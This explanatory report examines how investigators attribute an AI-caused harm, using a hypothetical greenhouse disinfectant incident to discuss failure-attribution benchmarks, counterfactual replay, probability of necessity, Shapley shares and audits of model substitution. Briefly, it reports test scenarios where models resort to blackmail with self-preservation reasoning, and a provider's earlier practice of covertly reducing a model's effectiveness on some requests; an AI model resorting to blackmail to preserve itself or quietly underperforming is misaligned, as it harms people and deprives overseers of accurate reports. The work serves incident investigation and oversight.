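Using several models should help locate the decisive step. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked models to rank suspicious steps and compared the rankings with those of human experts. On long runs, the best single model scored 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best mixture, two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, scored 0.50. Random ranking scored 0.13. In an incident investigation, including another company's model also avoids relying solely on the provider's model to evaluate itself.

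### Experts disagree too

The low accuracy partly reflects disagreement about the right answer. In and colleagues paid three experienced engineers to independently examine 289 failed runs and mark every step they thought contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. For example, one engineer might expect an agent to search the web first, while another might think it could start by writing code. In and colleagues argue that many failures have several reasonable attributions, and that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one.

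Other studies found more agreement. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), at least two of three annotators agreed on the critical error in 98.2% of the shorter runs and 91.9% of the longer ones. Chen and colleagues measured first-round agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic that corrects for chance, and got 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step.

The instructions explain much of the difference, because people who disagree about the full list of mistakes can still agree on the worst one. In and colleagues let people mark as many steps as they liked, gave them no guidance on what counts, and reported how often all three agreed. The annotators in *TRAJDEBUG* looked for one critical error, and two votes were enough to select it.

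Models' votes follow a similar pattern. *ReCast* (2026) asked three leading models to identify the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs, two agreed on 346, and the remaining 384 needed manual review. A provider could use the same procedure to decide which incidents its staff should read first. But unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models could share a bias.

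For an incident report, it is sensible to have at least two people label the trace separately before they discuss it, and to keep both versions. If they disagree about the greenhouse case, the AI Office should be told, because they probably disagree about what each component should have done.

### Blaming the originator or the checker

The definition from Who&When picks the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues use a different one for TraceElephant. Their decisive step is the earliest point at which failure became inevitable:

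*t*\* = min { *t* : every feasible continuation after step *t* fails }

On one account, a mistake does not settle the outcome as long as a later component has the job of catching it and still could. If an agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later misses it, the verifier is to blame under this account. Under the Who&When definition, the agent is to blame, because its mistake came first and correcting it would also have saved the run.

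One could call these the checker rule and the originator rule. In that example, the facts are the same under both rules, and both errors pass the but-for test. The rules differ only in which error counts as decisive. In the greenhouse case, the choice of rule determines which company is named in the report.

| What happened | Originator rule | Checker rule |
|---|---|---|
| The search returned the old sheet, the model followed it and the checker passed the answer. | The search step, so the software firm or the retailer | The company behind the checking model |
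| The search returned the *current* sheet, the model invented the claim that no ventilation was needed, and the checker passed the answer. | The main model's provider | The company behind the checking model |
| The model invented the claim, and the product had no checker. | The main model's provider | The main model's provider |

Under the checker rule, the main model's provider is never blamed when another company's checker should have caught the mistake. The same model invented safety advice in both of the last two rows, and other shops may use it without a checker. But findings under the originator rule would never show the AI Office that a popular checking model lets dangerous advice through, because some other component always made the mistake first.

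The checker rule also depends on the checker's job, because Chen and colleagues apply it where a component is explicitly responsible for catching the error. If the software firm had bought the checker to block abusive language, the rule would not apply. If the firm wanted it to catch dangerous advice but sent it only the one-sentence answer, it is debatable whether the checker could still have prevented the failure. An investigator might then blame step 3, where the firm's software selected what each component received.

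Taken literally, the checker rule could even identify the customer's action as the decisive step. An injury was not yet inevitable when the checker passed the answer, because the customer could still have opened the door. The investigator should therefore define the failure before applying either rule. For a question about the product's parts, the failure is the wrong answer on the screen, and whether that answer led to the injury is a separate question.

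Other researchers use their own tie-breakers. Liao and colleagues' software separates the step that introduced an error from later steps that only carried it forward. *HINTBench* (2026) labels a risky step by the direct mechanism of the error, regardless of the harm's severity. Wang and colleagues treat an incomplete search as a minor deviation if later steps could have made up for it, but they treat a step as decisive if the agent invents something to fill the gap. If the retailer's folder had contained no sheet and the main model had made up an answer, their approach would point to the model.

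These are conventions for repairing software, and no law has adopted any of them. The EU code does not require a provider to choose one, because it calls for the chain of events and the factors behind the output, including failed safeguards. Annotators in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) mark a set of contributing steps, which suits this duty better than identifying a single step. Marking a set also fits the NESS test, under which several steps can each be a cause.

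*TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) provides useful vocabulary for recording such a set, separating an error's origin, activation, first visible deviation, later symptoms and final form. In the greenhouse case, the origin is the old sheet in the folder, which predates the trace. The search activated the error. The deviation first became visible in the model's answer, the checker's approval was a later symptom, and the sentence on the customer's screen was the final form. A report with all five gives the AI Office enough information to apply either rule itself. A provider that names only one decisive step should at least state the rule it used, and should have chosen that rule before knowing who would be blamed under it.

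### Separating a retrieval error from the model's own

At step 4 the investigator has to decide whether the main model made a mistake or faithfully passed one on. The investigator can compare the retrieved text with the correct answer to see whether the text was enough to produce that answer, and with the output to see whether the model followed the text.

| Retrieved text | Model's output | Where the error probably lies |
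|---|---|---|
| Contains the correct answer | Contradicts it | The model |
| Contains the correct answer | Follows it, but the customer sees something else | Software after the model |
| Contains no answer | States one anyway, wrongly | The search or the folder, and also the model, which filled the gap |
| Contains a wrong answer | Follows it | The search or the folder, and possibly the model, if it ignored signs of trouble |
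| Contains a wrong answer | Is wrong in some other way | Both |

Chen and colleagues' experiment shows why locating the decisive step requires the model's actual input. With the inputs, an investigator can tell whether a component erred because information was missing or altered, or because its reasoning was faulty. Without them, the investigator can't tell whether the model invented a sentence or copied it from a bad document.

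The third row of the table is doubtful whenever a search returns something vaguely relevant. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Hailey Joren and colleagues found that Google's Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when it had no documents, and 66.1% when it had documents that did not contain enough to answer. Newer models may do better, but the study is a good reason not to blame the search alone when it returns too little. The model could also have prevented the error by saying that it did not know.

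Models also make errors when they have the information they need. *TRAJDEBUG* includes 400 failed runs from one benchmark. The critical error conflicted with the task in 52.4% of these runs and with the run's earlier history in 46.3%. Faulty reasoning was the most common source of error, at 60.7%, which *TRAJDEBUG* interprets as agents misreading the information they had accumulated. The runs did not test document search, so the figures do not apply to it directly, but they make it unsafe to assume that a wrong answer started with a wrong document.

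The term "sufficient" can also mislead. The old safety sheet contains a clear answer to the customer's question, so a reader who checked only for an answer would call it sufficient. The investigator has to compare the old sheet with the current one and with the formula in the customer's bottle. By that standard, the case belongs in the fourth row.

The next step is to divide responsibility for the retrieval error between the software firm and the retailer. If the copy of the folder from 12 October contains both sheets, the software firm's search returned the wrong one, although the retailer had also failed to delete that sheet. If the copy contains only the old sheet, the search had nothing better to return, and the retailer is the obvious company to investigate.

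The investigator should also examine the answer's two faults separately. The false claim about ventilation matches the old sheet. The answer also fails to warn about fumes in a closed space. The ban on caveats may explain that omission, or the model may seldom give such warnings anyway. If the provider labelled the whole answer a retrieval error, the report would leave out this second fault.

Sometimes even a careful reading of the record doesn't show what caused a failure. The annotators in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* found failures that could have come from either bad reasoning or an uninformative tool result, and settled them by discussion. The greenhouse case is harder because no trace can show whether the model's sentence came from the old sheet or from its training. To find out, the provider has to run the request again without the sheet.

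## Testing what would have happened without the model's contribution

The main model's provider can run this test on its own computers, because its log contains the full text that the model received on 12 October. In this method, which engineers call counterfactual replay, they rerun a recorded case with one component changed and see whether the outcome changes. A single rerun proves very little because the model's answers vary. The provider must measure how often the harmful answer appears with and without the old safety sheet, with and without the ban on caveats, and with its own model or another one. From these rates it can work out how likely it is that the answer would not have occurred without its model, although the result depends heavily on what it puts in the model's place.

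### Replaying a recorded run

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats a run as a causal model, in which each step depends on the steps before it and on chance. A run is a sequence

τ = [*s*₀, (*a*₁, *o*₁), …, (*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ), *y*]

where *s*₀ is the starting input, *a*ₖ is the model's action at step *k*, *o*ₖ is what a tool returned, and *y* scores the outcome between 0 and 1. Shah's open-source tool then works as follows:

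1. Restore the exact input that the model had at the step under test, and keep all earlier steps as the log recorded them.
2. Change one thing. The tool can draw the action again from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the text in the model's input, or swap in another model from that step on.
3. Let the run continue to its end, with the model making every later decision afresh.
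4. Repeat this many times and count the bad outcomes.
5. Compare that rate with the outcome of the original run, and give a confidence interval for the difference.

In the greenhouse case, the provider would replace a tool's result to test the effect of the old sheet, edit the input to test the effect of the ban on caveats, and use a different model to test the original model's contribution.

Comparing a repaired run with the original failure can mislead, because the original run might also have succeeded on a second try. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for this with a placebo. The researchers collected 62 failed runs from a simulated back office and asked models to repair each one by replacing a single action. After each replacement, the same agent continued five times. The researchers then repeated this with the agent's original action and subtracted that success rate. When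 they picked steps at random and changed nothing, the agent still succeeded in 27.7% of the continuations. In one run, a model proposed a different refund amount and the agent then failed all five times, although it succeeded three times out of five with the original refund.

A model provider could make the same mistake by swapping in a more cautious model, getting a safe answer on the first try and concluding that its own model had caused the accident. Its own model might also have given a safe answer on a second try.

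Canale and Soulis also warn that a step whose correction prevents a failure may not be the root cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step can make the run succeed. Replay can therefore identify changes that would have prevented a failure, but not which company should have made them.

### When the later steps change too

Redrawing one step also redraws every later step. Suppose an agent looks up an order, decides to pay an improper refund and pays it. If an investigator redraws the harmless lookup, the agent also decides again and may decide differently, so the lookup seems to matter. Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the latest step where redrawing still makes a detectable difference to the outcome.

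This rule would be misleading in the greenhouse case. The search would probably return the same old sheet every time, so redrawing the search result would only give the model another chance to answer. The rule would point to the model's answer, or to the checker if its verdict varies, regardless of what was in the retailer's folder. Like the checker rule in failure attribution, it is biased towards late components. The provider has to replace the sheet to learn what effect it had.

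Shah validated the tool on small artificial models with a known causal structure. In a three-step case, it identified the step that decided the outcome. In another case, where the run failed only if two steps both went wrong, it assigned those steps 0.44 and 0.45 of the responsibility and a third step about 0. The total was 0.909, compared with the correct value of 0.91. These results show that the calculations work when the structure is simple and known, but not that they work on a real incident, where the correct answer is unknown. The demonstrations also used imitation tools, and Shah excludes real tools with side effects.

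Even so, rerunning gives better evidence than reading a log. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) groups the tool with two similar methods and describes them as the closest available approximation to an event's own contribution.

Investigators should be especially careful with a model's written reasoning. If they delete a sentence such as "the sheet says no ventilation is needed" to see whether the answer changes, a model that still has the sheet in its input may simply write the sentence again. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) counts how many redraws it takes to remove a sentence's content for good, and measures its effect only then. It found that edits from outside the model had small and unstable effects compared with redrawing. In test scenarios where models resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little influence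 on the decision, so a plausible motive in the reasoning is weak evidence of a cause. *Thought Anchors* (2025) also addresses the problem of models rewriting deleted sentences, by counting only the redraws that differ in meaning from the original.

### Correcting each step instead

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces an action with a correct one instead of resampling it. A language model reads the failed run together with the right solution. Working forward from the first step, it proposes small corrections that do not reveal the solution, and the software reruns everything after each one. The first correction that turns failure into success marks the decisive error. The researchers also introduced errors into steps of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. This gave them more than 2,000 labelled failures, which they used to train a small attribution model.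 On Who&When, that model found the right step in at most 43% of cases.

One of their examples resembles the greenhouse accident. A group of agents had to find the region where a company sold the most infant formula in early 2024. One agent fetched a file with the wrong date at step 2, but the mistake became apparent only at step 11.

This method has two weaknesses as evidence about an accident. The corrections come from a model that knows the right answer, so they show that the failure was avoidable, not that any real alternative model or prompt would have avoided it. The published procedure also accepts a single successful rerun as proof that the corrected step caused the failure. Suppose a run has ten harmless steps before the real mistake, and the rerun for each has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding by luck. The procedure would then wrongly identify a harmless step as the cause about 65%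 of the time, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Wang and colleagues have a language model predict, without a rerun, how a correction would have changed the outcome. This takes much less computation and could help a provider choose what to rerun. But an official cannot verify the result by asking for another prediction.

### Why nobody can repeat the original run exactly

A model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0, the setting at which the software always picks the most likely next token (piece of text). Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which an open Qwen model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York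 City".

Server load was the main reason the answers differed. A server processes several users' requests together, and how many there are affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Because of rounding, a different order gives slightly different sums. With software that fixes the order, all 1,000 answers were identical, although a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. A provider could use such software, but it can't recover the server load at the moment of the accident. Identical answers would not help much either, because 200 copies of one answer are only one observation. The provider should keep the original sampling settings and measure a rate.

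*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a way to get closer to the original run. If the software saved its random numbers, an investigator can change the prompt and replay the run with the same numbers, so that any difference comes from the prompt rather than chance. However, once the two answers diverge, the same number applies to a different word. It is also hard to see how random numbers from one model could carry over to another with a different vocabulary. Shah leaves this approach as a future refinement.

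Changes in model versions are a bigger problem for outsiders. A provider may update or retire a model while its customers keep using the same name for it. Canale and Soulis note that researchers can pin a model to one version if its weights are downloadable, but not if they reach it through a company's servers. The garden provider should save the exact weights and the settings of the request as soon as it learns of the accident. If it reran the request on the current model in January, it might be testing a different model from the one that answered the customer.

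Live tools change as well. The retailer has deleted the old sheet, so the same search would now return something else. An agent that can place orders could also place them again during a test. *AgentCheck* (2026) puts software between an agent and its tools that records each call and can alter the response on a rerun. The provider could use something similar to return either safety sheet. But if a changed model makes a call that the original never made, the recording has no response for it, and the provider needs a copy of the whole environment. Canale and Soulis built theirs so that they could replay every recorded action and confirm that every result matched exactly before changing anything.

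Before testing any alternative, the provider should rerun the unchanged request. If the harmful answer never appeared in 200 reruns, its true rate would very probably be below 1.5%. A mistake in the reruns, such as a missing line of text or the wrong model version, would be a more likely explanation than a rare event in the original run.

### Eight settings for the greenhouse accident

The greenhouse case needs no live tools, because the provider can edit the logged input directly. The provider tests three factors, each against an alternative:

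- *R* is the outdated safety sheet. The alternative is the correct sheet.
- *P* is the prompt that bans caveats. The alternative is a neutral prompt.
- *M* is the deployed model. The alternative is a cautious reference model, which the provider could have supplied at the time.

Three factors give eight combinations, and the provider runs each one 200 times. The provider counts an answer as harmful if it omits a warning about fumes and says that the product needs no ventilation. The provider fixes this rule beforehand, and the people who apply it don't know which combination produced each answer. All the results here are invented.

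| Factors present | Harmful answers in 200 reruns | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *R* | 20 | 0.10 |
| *P* | 0 | 0 |
| *M* | 4 | 0.02 |
| *R* and *P* | 40 | 0.20 |
| *R* and *M* | 60 | 0.30 |
| *P* and *M* | 10 | 0.05 |
| *R*, *P* and *M* | 120 | 0.60 |

Each factor alone rarely produces the harmful answer (the three rates add up to 12%), but together they produce it in 60% of reruns. The deployed model rarely gives the harmful answer when the sheet is correct, and the cautious model gives it in 20% of reruns when the sheet and the prompt are both bad.

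To measure the effect of *M* in the accident, the provider compares the last row with the row for *R* and *P*. Replacing its model lowers the rate from 0.60 to 0.20, a difference of 0.40. With 200 reruns per setting, the 95% interval is

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.20 × 0.80/200) ≈ 0.31 to 0.49

so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

These eight settings don't show whether the model learned the wrong advice in training, because a correct sheet might override the mistake and hide it. The provider therefore adds a ninth setting, with the original prompt and no sheet. If the deployed model gives the harmful answer in 12 of those 200 reruns (6%), it seldom produces the claim from memory, and the sentence on 12 October very probably came from the sheet.

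Reading the sheet alone would not have established this. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) removed documents one at a time from what a search agent had read and reran the rest of each search. Over 23,322 observations, a document's apparent usefulness had almost no relation to the effect of removing it (rank correlation −0.026). For example, one question asked which party a former governor of Hawaii belonged to. A passage that did not mention a party still mattered because it gave the agent the governor's name to search for.

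About 36% of the documents looked useless, but removing them made the run worse. Some of that is probably noise, since the average effect of a removal was close to zero. The researchers don't claim that their results hold for any agent except the one they tested, so the provider has to run its tests on the model that gave the answer.

### The probability of necessity

A drop from 0.60 to 0.20 describes what would happen over many requests. The provider needs to know about one request, which did end in a harmful answer. Judea Pearl defined a suitable measure in 1999, the probability of necessity. This is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without a factor, given that both the factor and the harm were present. In the notation of Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, it is

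PN = P(*Y*ₓ′ = false | *X* = true, *Y* = true)

where *X* is the factor, *Y* is the harm and *Y*ₓ′ is what would have happened to *Y* without *X*.

No experiment can measure this directly, because nobody can observe the same request both with and without the factor. But the two rates limit what it can be. Let *p*₁ be the rate with the factor and *p*₀ the rate without it. Tian and Pearl show that

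max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁

To see why, suppose there were 100 requests exactly like the one on 12 October. The deployed model gives the harmful answer to 60 of them and the cautious model to 20. Even if those 20 were all among the 60, the cautious model would have avoided the harmful answer in the other 40, so the probability of necessity is at least 40/60, or 0.67. If the 20 were all among the requests that the deployed model did not answer harmfully, the cautious model would have avoided all 60 harmful answers, so the upper bound is 1.

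| Factor | Rate without it | Lower bound of PN | 95% interval for that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old sheet (*R*) | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Deployed model (*M*) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.55 to 0.75 |
| Prompt (*P*) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.61 |

The upper bound is 1 for all three. The lower bounds add up to more than 1 because several factors can each have been necessary.

Under a standard of "more probable than not", the provider should accept that both the sheet and its model were causes of the answer. The prompt is on the borderline, and 200 reruns cannot settle whether it was a cause. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a factor to more than double the risk. Doubling the risk gives a lower bound of exactly 0.5 on the probability that the factor was a cause, so anything more meets the standard. The rule is conservative because the true probability can be well above the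 lower bound.

The lower bound would be the exact probability of necessity if replacing the factor could never turn a safe answer into a harmful one, which is hard to believe for randomly generated text. If the randomness in the two models' answers is instead assumed to be independent, the probability of necessity for *M* is 0.80, which is how often the cautious model answers safely. Independence seems natural for two separate models, but reruns cannot confirm it, so the provider should report the bounds. The provider might be able to narrow them, because *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens such bounds when part of the causal structure is known.

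A provider could not defend itself just by saying that its model is right 98% of the time. If the deployed model gave the harmful answer in 2% of reruns and the cautious model in 0.5%, the lower bound would be 0.75, higher than in the actual example. The provider would need many more reruns to measure such small rates.

The bounds apply only if the reruns resemble the accident, so the provider uses the logged request rather than an average of its safety tests. Tian and Pearl use a hypothetical lawsuit over a drug, with invented figures, to show how misleading an average can be about the people who were actually harmed. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients who took the drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 who did not. From these figures alone, one might estimate a probability of necessity of only 0.125. But among people who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users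 died. Combining the two sets of data shows that everyone who chose the drug and died would have survived without it.

So far, the provider has tested only the answer, not the injury. If there is a 90% probability that a safe answer would have led the customer to open the door, the lower bound for the injury falls from 0.67 to 0.60. If the probability is under 75%, the bound falls below one half. The customer's account therefore matters as much as another thousand reruns.

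Like the but-for test, the probability of necessity can miss both causes when either of two faults would have been enough to produce the harm. Tian and Pearl warn that it is too crude for processes with several stages. If the value is low, the provider can use the other settings to apply the NESS test, under which a model that raises the rate a lot when another fault is absent may still be a cause.

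### Why Shapley shares answer a different question

Some tools, including Shah's, also divide the outcome into shares. They use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. One adds the factors one at a time, notes how much the rate rises when each factor arrives, and averages this over every possible order. Three factors have six orders. For *M*, they give the following:

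| Position of *M* | Number of orders | Rise when *M* arrives |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.02 |
| After *R* only | 1 | 0.20 |
| After *P* only | 1 | 0.05 |
| Last | 2 | 0.40 |

The average is (2 × 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 2 × 0.40)/6 ≈ 0.18. The same calculation gives about 0.30 for the sheet and 0.12 for the prompt. The shares add up to 0.60, the rate with all three factors present.

A but-for question concerns the situation on 12 October, when the sheet and the prompt were both bad. Replacing the model in that situation lowers the rate by 0.40, more than twice the model's share of the risk (0.18 out of 0.60, or 30%). The share also averages over situations that never occurred, such as the deployed model with a correct sheet, so a provider cannot use it to conclude that its model was probably not the cause. The same but-for comparison gives 0.55 for the sheet and 0.30 for the prompt. The three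 effects add up to 1.25, and they need not add up to 0.60.

The shares also depend on how finely the investigator divides the other causes. Suppose the old sheet reached the model only because the retailer did not delete it *and* the search did not rank the newer one above it. If the provider lists these as two factors, the share of *M* falls from 0.18 to about 0.14, even though the accident is the same and replacing the model still lowers the rate by 0.40. A provider could therefore reduce its share by dividing its customers' mistakes into more factors.

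Shares are still useful for deciding what to repair, because they show that the sheet does the most damage across all the combinations. But the number of reruns grows quickly as factors are added. Ten factors have 1,024 combinations, which would take more than 200,000 reruns at 200 each, so Shah estimates the shares from a random sample of orders.

### What to put in the model's place

The calculations so far have used the provider's own cautious model as the baseline (what replaces the deployed model). Other baselines give very different results with the same sheet and prompt. For example, a rival company's model might give the harmful answer in 55% of reruns.

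| Baseline | Rate of the harmful answer | PN lies between | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, so no answer | 0 | 1 and 1 | Was the model involved at all? |
| The provider's cautious model | 0.20 | 0.67 and 1 | Could the provider have prevented the answer with a safer model? |
| A rival's model | 0.55 | 0.08 and 0.75 | Would the customer have been safer if the software firm had bought another model? |

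Without the model there is no answer, so the result is always 1. This baseline can show that the model was involved, which starts the deadline for a first report under the EU code. It is not useful for root cause analysis, because any model that wrote a harmful answer would get the same score.

The provider has shown that the two models fail about equally often, but not that they fail on the same occasions, so it has not proved that any model would have done the same. With the rival's model, the lower bound on the probability of necessity falls to 0.08, which seems to help the provider a great deal, and the difference of 0.05 between the two failure rates could easily be chance. (The provider would need about 1,500 reruns per setting to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small.) But the upper bound is 0.75, because the rival's model answers safely in 45 of the 100 imagined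 requests, and all 45 could be among the 60 where the deployed model fails. If the two models fail independently, the probability of necessity is 0.45.

A rival's model is also the wrong baseline for deciding whether to report. If three companies sold equally dangerous models, each could argue that the other two models would have caused the same harm, and none would report to the AI Office. Tort law generally compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had acted properly, not if the victim had dealt with another careless company. This supports using a cautious model as the baseline. The rule on intervening human conduct in New York's original RAISE bill did too, since it depended on whether a different design could reasonably have prevented the harm.

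Other questions need different baselines. For California's exclusion of information that is publicly available without a foundation model, the baseline is what the customer could have found in a similar form on ordinary websites. If the AI Office wants to know whether a recent update created the problem, the provider should rerun the request on the previous version. For a proposed fix, the baseline is the repaired model, which the provider should also test on other safety questions.

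A cautious baseline can also be unfair to the provider. A model that refused every question about chemicals would never give the harmful answer, so almost any useful model would look like a cause by comparison. The baseline should therefore be a model that was available on the day of the accident and could answer ordinary customers' questions reasonably well. The provider should choose it before seeing any results and report every baseline it tried, so that it can't test several models and report only the one that makes its own look best.

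### The root cause statement

In its final report on the greenhouse accident, the main model's provider could write:

> On 12 October, our model told a customer that a disinfectant needed no ventilation, and did not warn about fumes. Its input contained an outdated safety sheet and an instruction to leave out caveats. We reran the logged request 200 times in each setting, with the same model version and sampling settings. Our model gave a harmful answer in 60% of reruns with the original input, 5% with the correct sheet, 6% with no sheet and 30% with a neutral prompt, so the false claim very probably came from the sheet. A more cautious model, which we could have supplied at the time, gave a harmful answer in 20% of reruns with the original input. Given that the harmful answer occurred, the probability that this model would have avoided it is at least 67% (95% interval for this bound: 55%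 to 75%). The corresponding minimum is 92% for replacing the sheet and 50% for replacing the prompt. We conclude that our model's tendency to repeat unsafe advice without a warning was, more probably than not, a cause of the answer, as was the outdated sheet. The prompt may have been another cause, but our tests do not settle this. A rival's model gave a harmful answer in 55% of reruns, but this does not show that it would have failed on this occasion, and we do not rely on it. Our tests cover only the cause of the answer. On the cause of the injury, the customer has told us that a warning would have led them to open the door. We counted our model's answers before any other component checked them, so the figures do not show what the assistant's checking model contributed.

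## When several models share in the harm

The root cause statement rests on the assumption that the provider's own model wrote the answer the customer saw. That assumption is safe in the greenhouse case because the provider found the exchange in its log. But many products send each request to one of several models, so an investigator may first have to prove which one answered. Even when that is clear, several models may have caused harm together although each behaved reasonably, and each provider may have a duty to report it.

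### Which model answered

Suppose the software firm had bought access through a gateway, a service that resells many companies' models through one interface. The gateway might send easy questions to a cheaper model, or switch to another when the requested model is busy. It might also run a quantized copy, with weights rounded to save memory. In any of these cases, the firm's settings would show which model it requested but not which model or version answered.

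Providers also switch models themselves. According to Anthropic's support pages, automated checks on requests to its Claude Fable models can visibly pass a flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that flagged biology questions to Fable 5 go to Opus 5. The software developer Simon Willison describes an outcry over Anthropic's original policy of limiting Fable's effectiveness on certain AI research requests without telling the user. The company apologised and made those requests fall back visibly too. A product's log can record a visible switch, but if the switch is hidden, the builder will be wrong about which model produced the answer.

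Some resellers may be substituting another model for the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 model interfaces from three unofficial resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares an interface's answers with the known output patterns of different models. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. A low score does not prove that another model answered, and the researchers warn that even a fingerprint match only supports that conclusion. Still, a patient harmed by an answer from a reseller could easily blame the wrong model.

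### Comparing an interface with a reference model

An auditor can send the same prompts to the suspect interface and to a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, score the similarity *k* of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token. They then compute

*D* = E[*k*(*r*, *r*′)] + E[*k*(*a*, *a*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*r*, *a*)]

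where E is an average, *r* and *r*′ are reference answers to a prompt, and *a* and *a*′ are the interface's answers to it. If one model wrote them all, the three averages should agree and *D* should be close to zero. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models failed this test.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the interface. The test ranks that answer among many answers from a reference model. If the two models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly across prompts. The prompts look like ordinary questions, so a dishonest seller can't easily spot the test and switch to the real model.

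Swapping only some requests is harder to detect. If a seller swaps a share ρ of them, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of receiving even one swapped answer needs

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ρ)

requests, which is 29 if the share is 10% and 299 if it is 1%. In practice the auditor needs more, because the swapped answers do not come labelled.

To find answers that did not come from the claimed model, *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures how improbable each answer is under that model. Honest hosts use different temperatures and default prompts, which shift all the answers together, so the method first corrects for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers whose improbability still exceeds the expected level by more than three standard deviations.

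That requires the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for most leading models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents a test called IRIS that works without them, by prompting models for random digits or strings. The outputs are not truly random, and their patterns differ between models, so a classifier trained on known models can often identify the substitute and estimate its share of the traffic.

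| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests | Chance of detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy | About 250 | 77% (median) if the host has quantized or watermarked the model | 5% |
| Mei and colleagues | The claimed model's weights | 200 | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings if the host swaps 10% of requests | At most 6.9% on any of 26 honest interfaces |
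| IRIS | Answers from a trusted interface and from likely substitutes | Set by a pilot study | 85% on average if the host swaps 30%, for models distinct enough to test | 1.7% |

The exceptions matter for incident work. In one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model, running on its developer's own platform. With long answers, Mei and colleagues' test never had more than a 7% chance of detecting it, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them swapped. An investigator might need to detect just such a substitute, such as an old release that somebody forgot to retire. IRIS, by contrast, flagged 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same model, because they used different number formats or low-level software. A failed test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a different model answered.

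All these tests describe an interface over many requests, while the investigator wants to know about one. Suppose that a gateway sends 30% of requests to a substitute, which gives the harmful answer in 90% of reruns, compared with 60% for the advertised model. Given that the customer received the harmful answer, the probability that the substitute wrote it is

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

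The advertised model is still more likely to have produced the output, but this is weak evidence for a root cause analysis. The gateway may also have changed its routing since the accident.

### Signed records

A signed record made at the time is much better evidence about a single answer. In *AEX* (Guan, 2026), the company that returns an answer signs a hash of the request together with a hash of the answer. A trusted gateway that rewrites the request or the answer adds its own signed receipt, so an investigator can see who changed the text. The signature does not prove which weights produced the answer, and a dishonest company could sign a false record.

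Other designs try to close that gap. The receipt in *EigenAI* (2026) includes the model's name, and the software is deterministic, so rerunning the request in the same environment must give exactly the same output. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model in advance and stores the numerical scores behind each token, which takes about one kilobyte per token. An auditor can then demand proof for randomly chosen answers. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes proofs that anyone could check on an ordinary processor, without learning a closed model's weights.

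According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs its models' reasoning, and Google signs reasoning and tool calls, but OpenAI has no equivalent. These signatures let a company recognise its own model's output when a customer sends it back, but outsiders cannot use them to verify where an answer came from.

The greenhouse investigators don't need to do any of this if the software firm's log and the provider's log contain the same answer under the same request identifier.

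### When no single step decides

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, describe three ways in which an investigator can fail to find the agent that caused a harm:

- **Traceability:** the records are incomplete or fragmented.
- **Classification:** the records are complete, but the decisive step is hard to identify.
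- **Diffuse causation:** there is no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

To address gaps in records between companies, Reid and colleagues recommend a shared identity system that distinguishes every running copy of an agent, and a common log in which each company signs its own part.

They also think better record-keeping would solve the problem of classification. That seems optimistic, since the best attribution tools still miss the decisive step in most long runs, even with the full trace.

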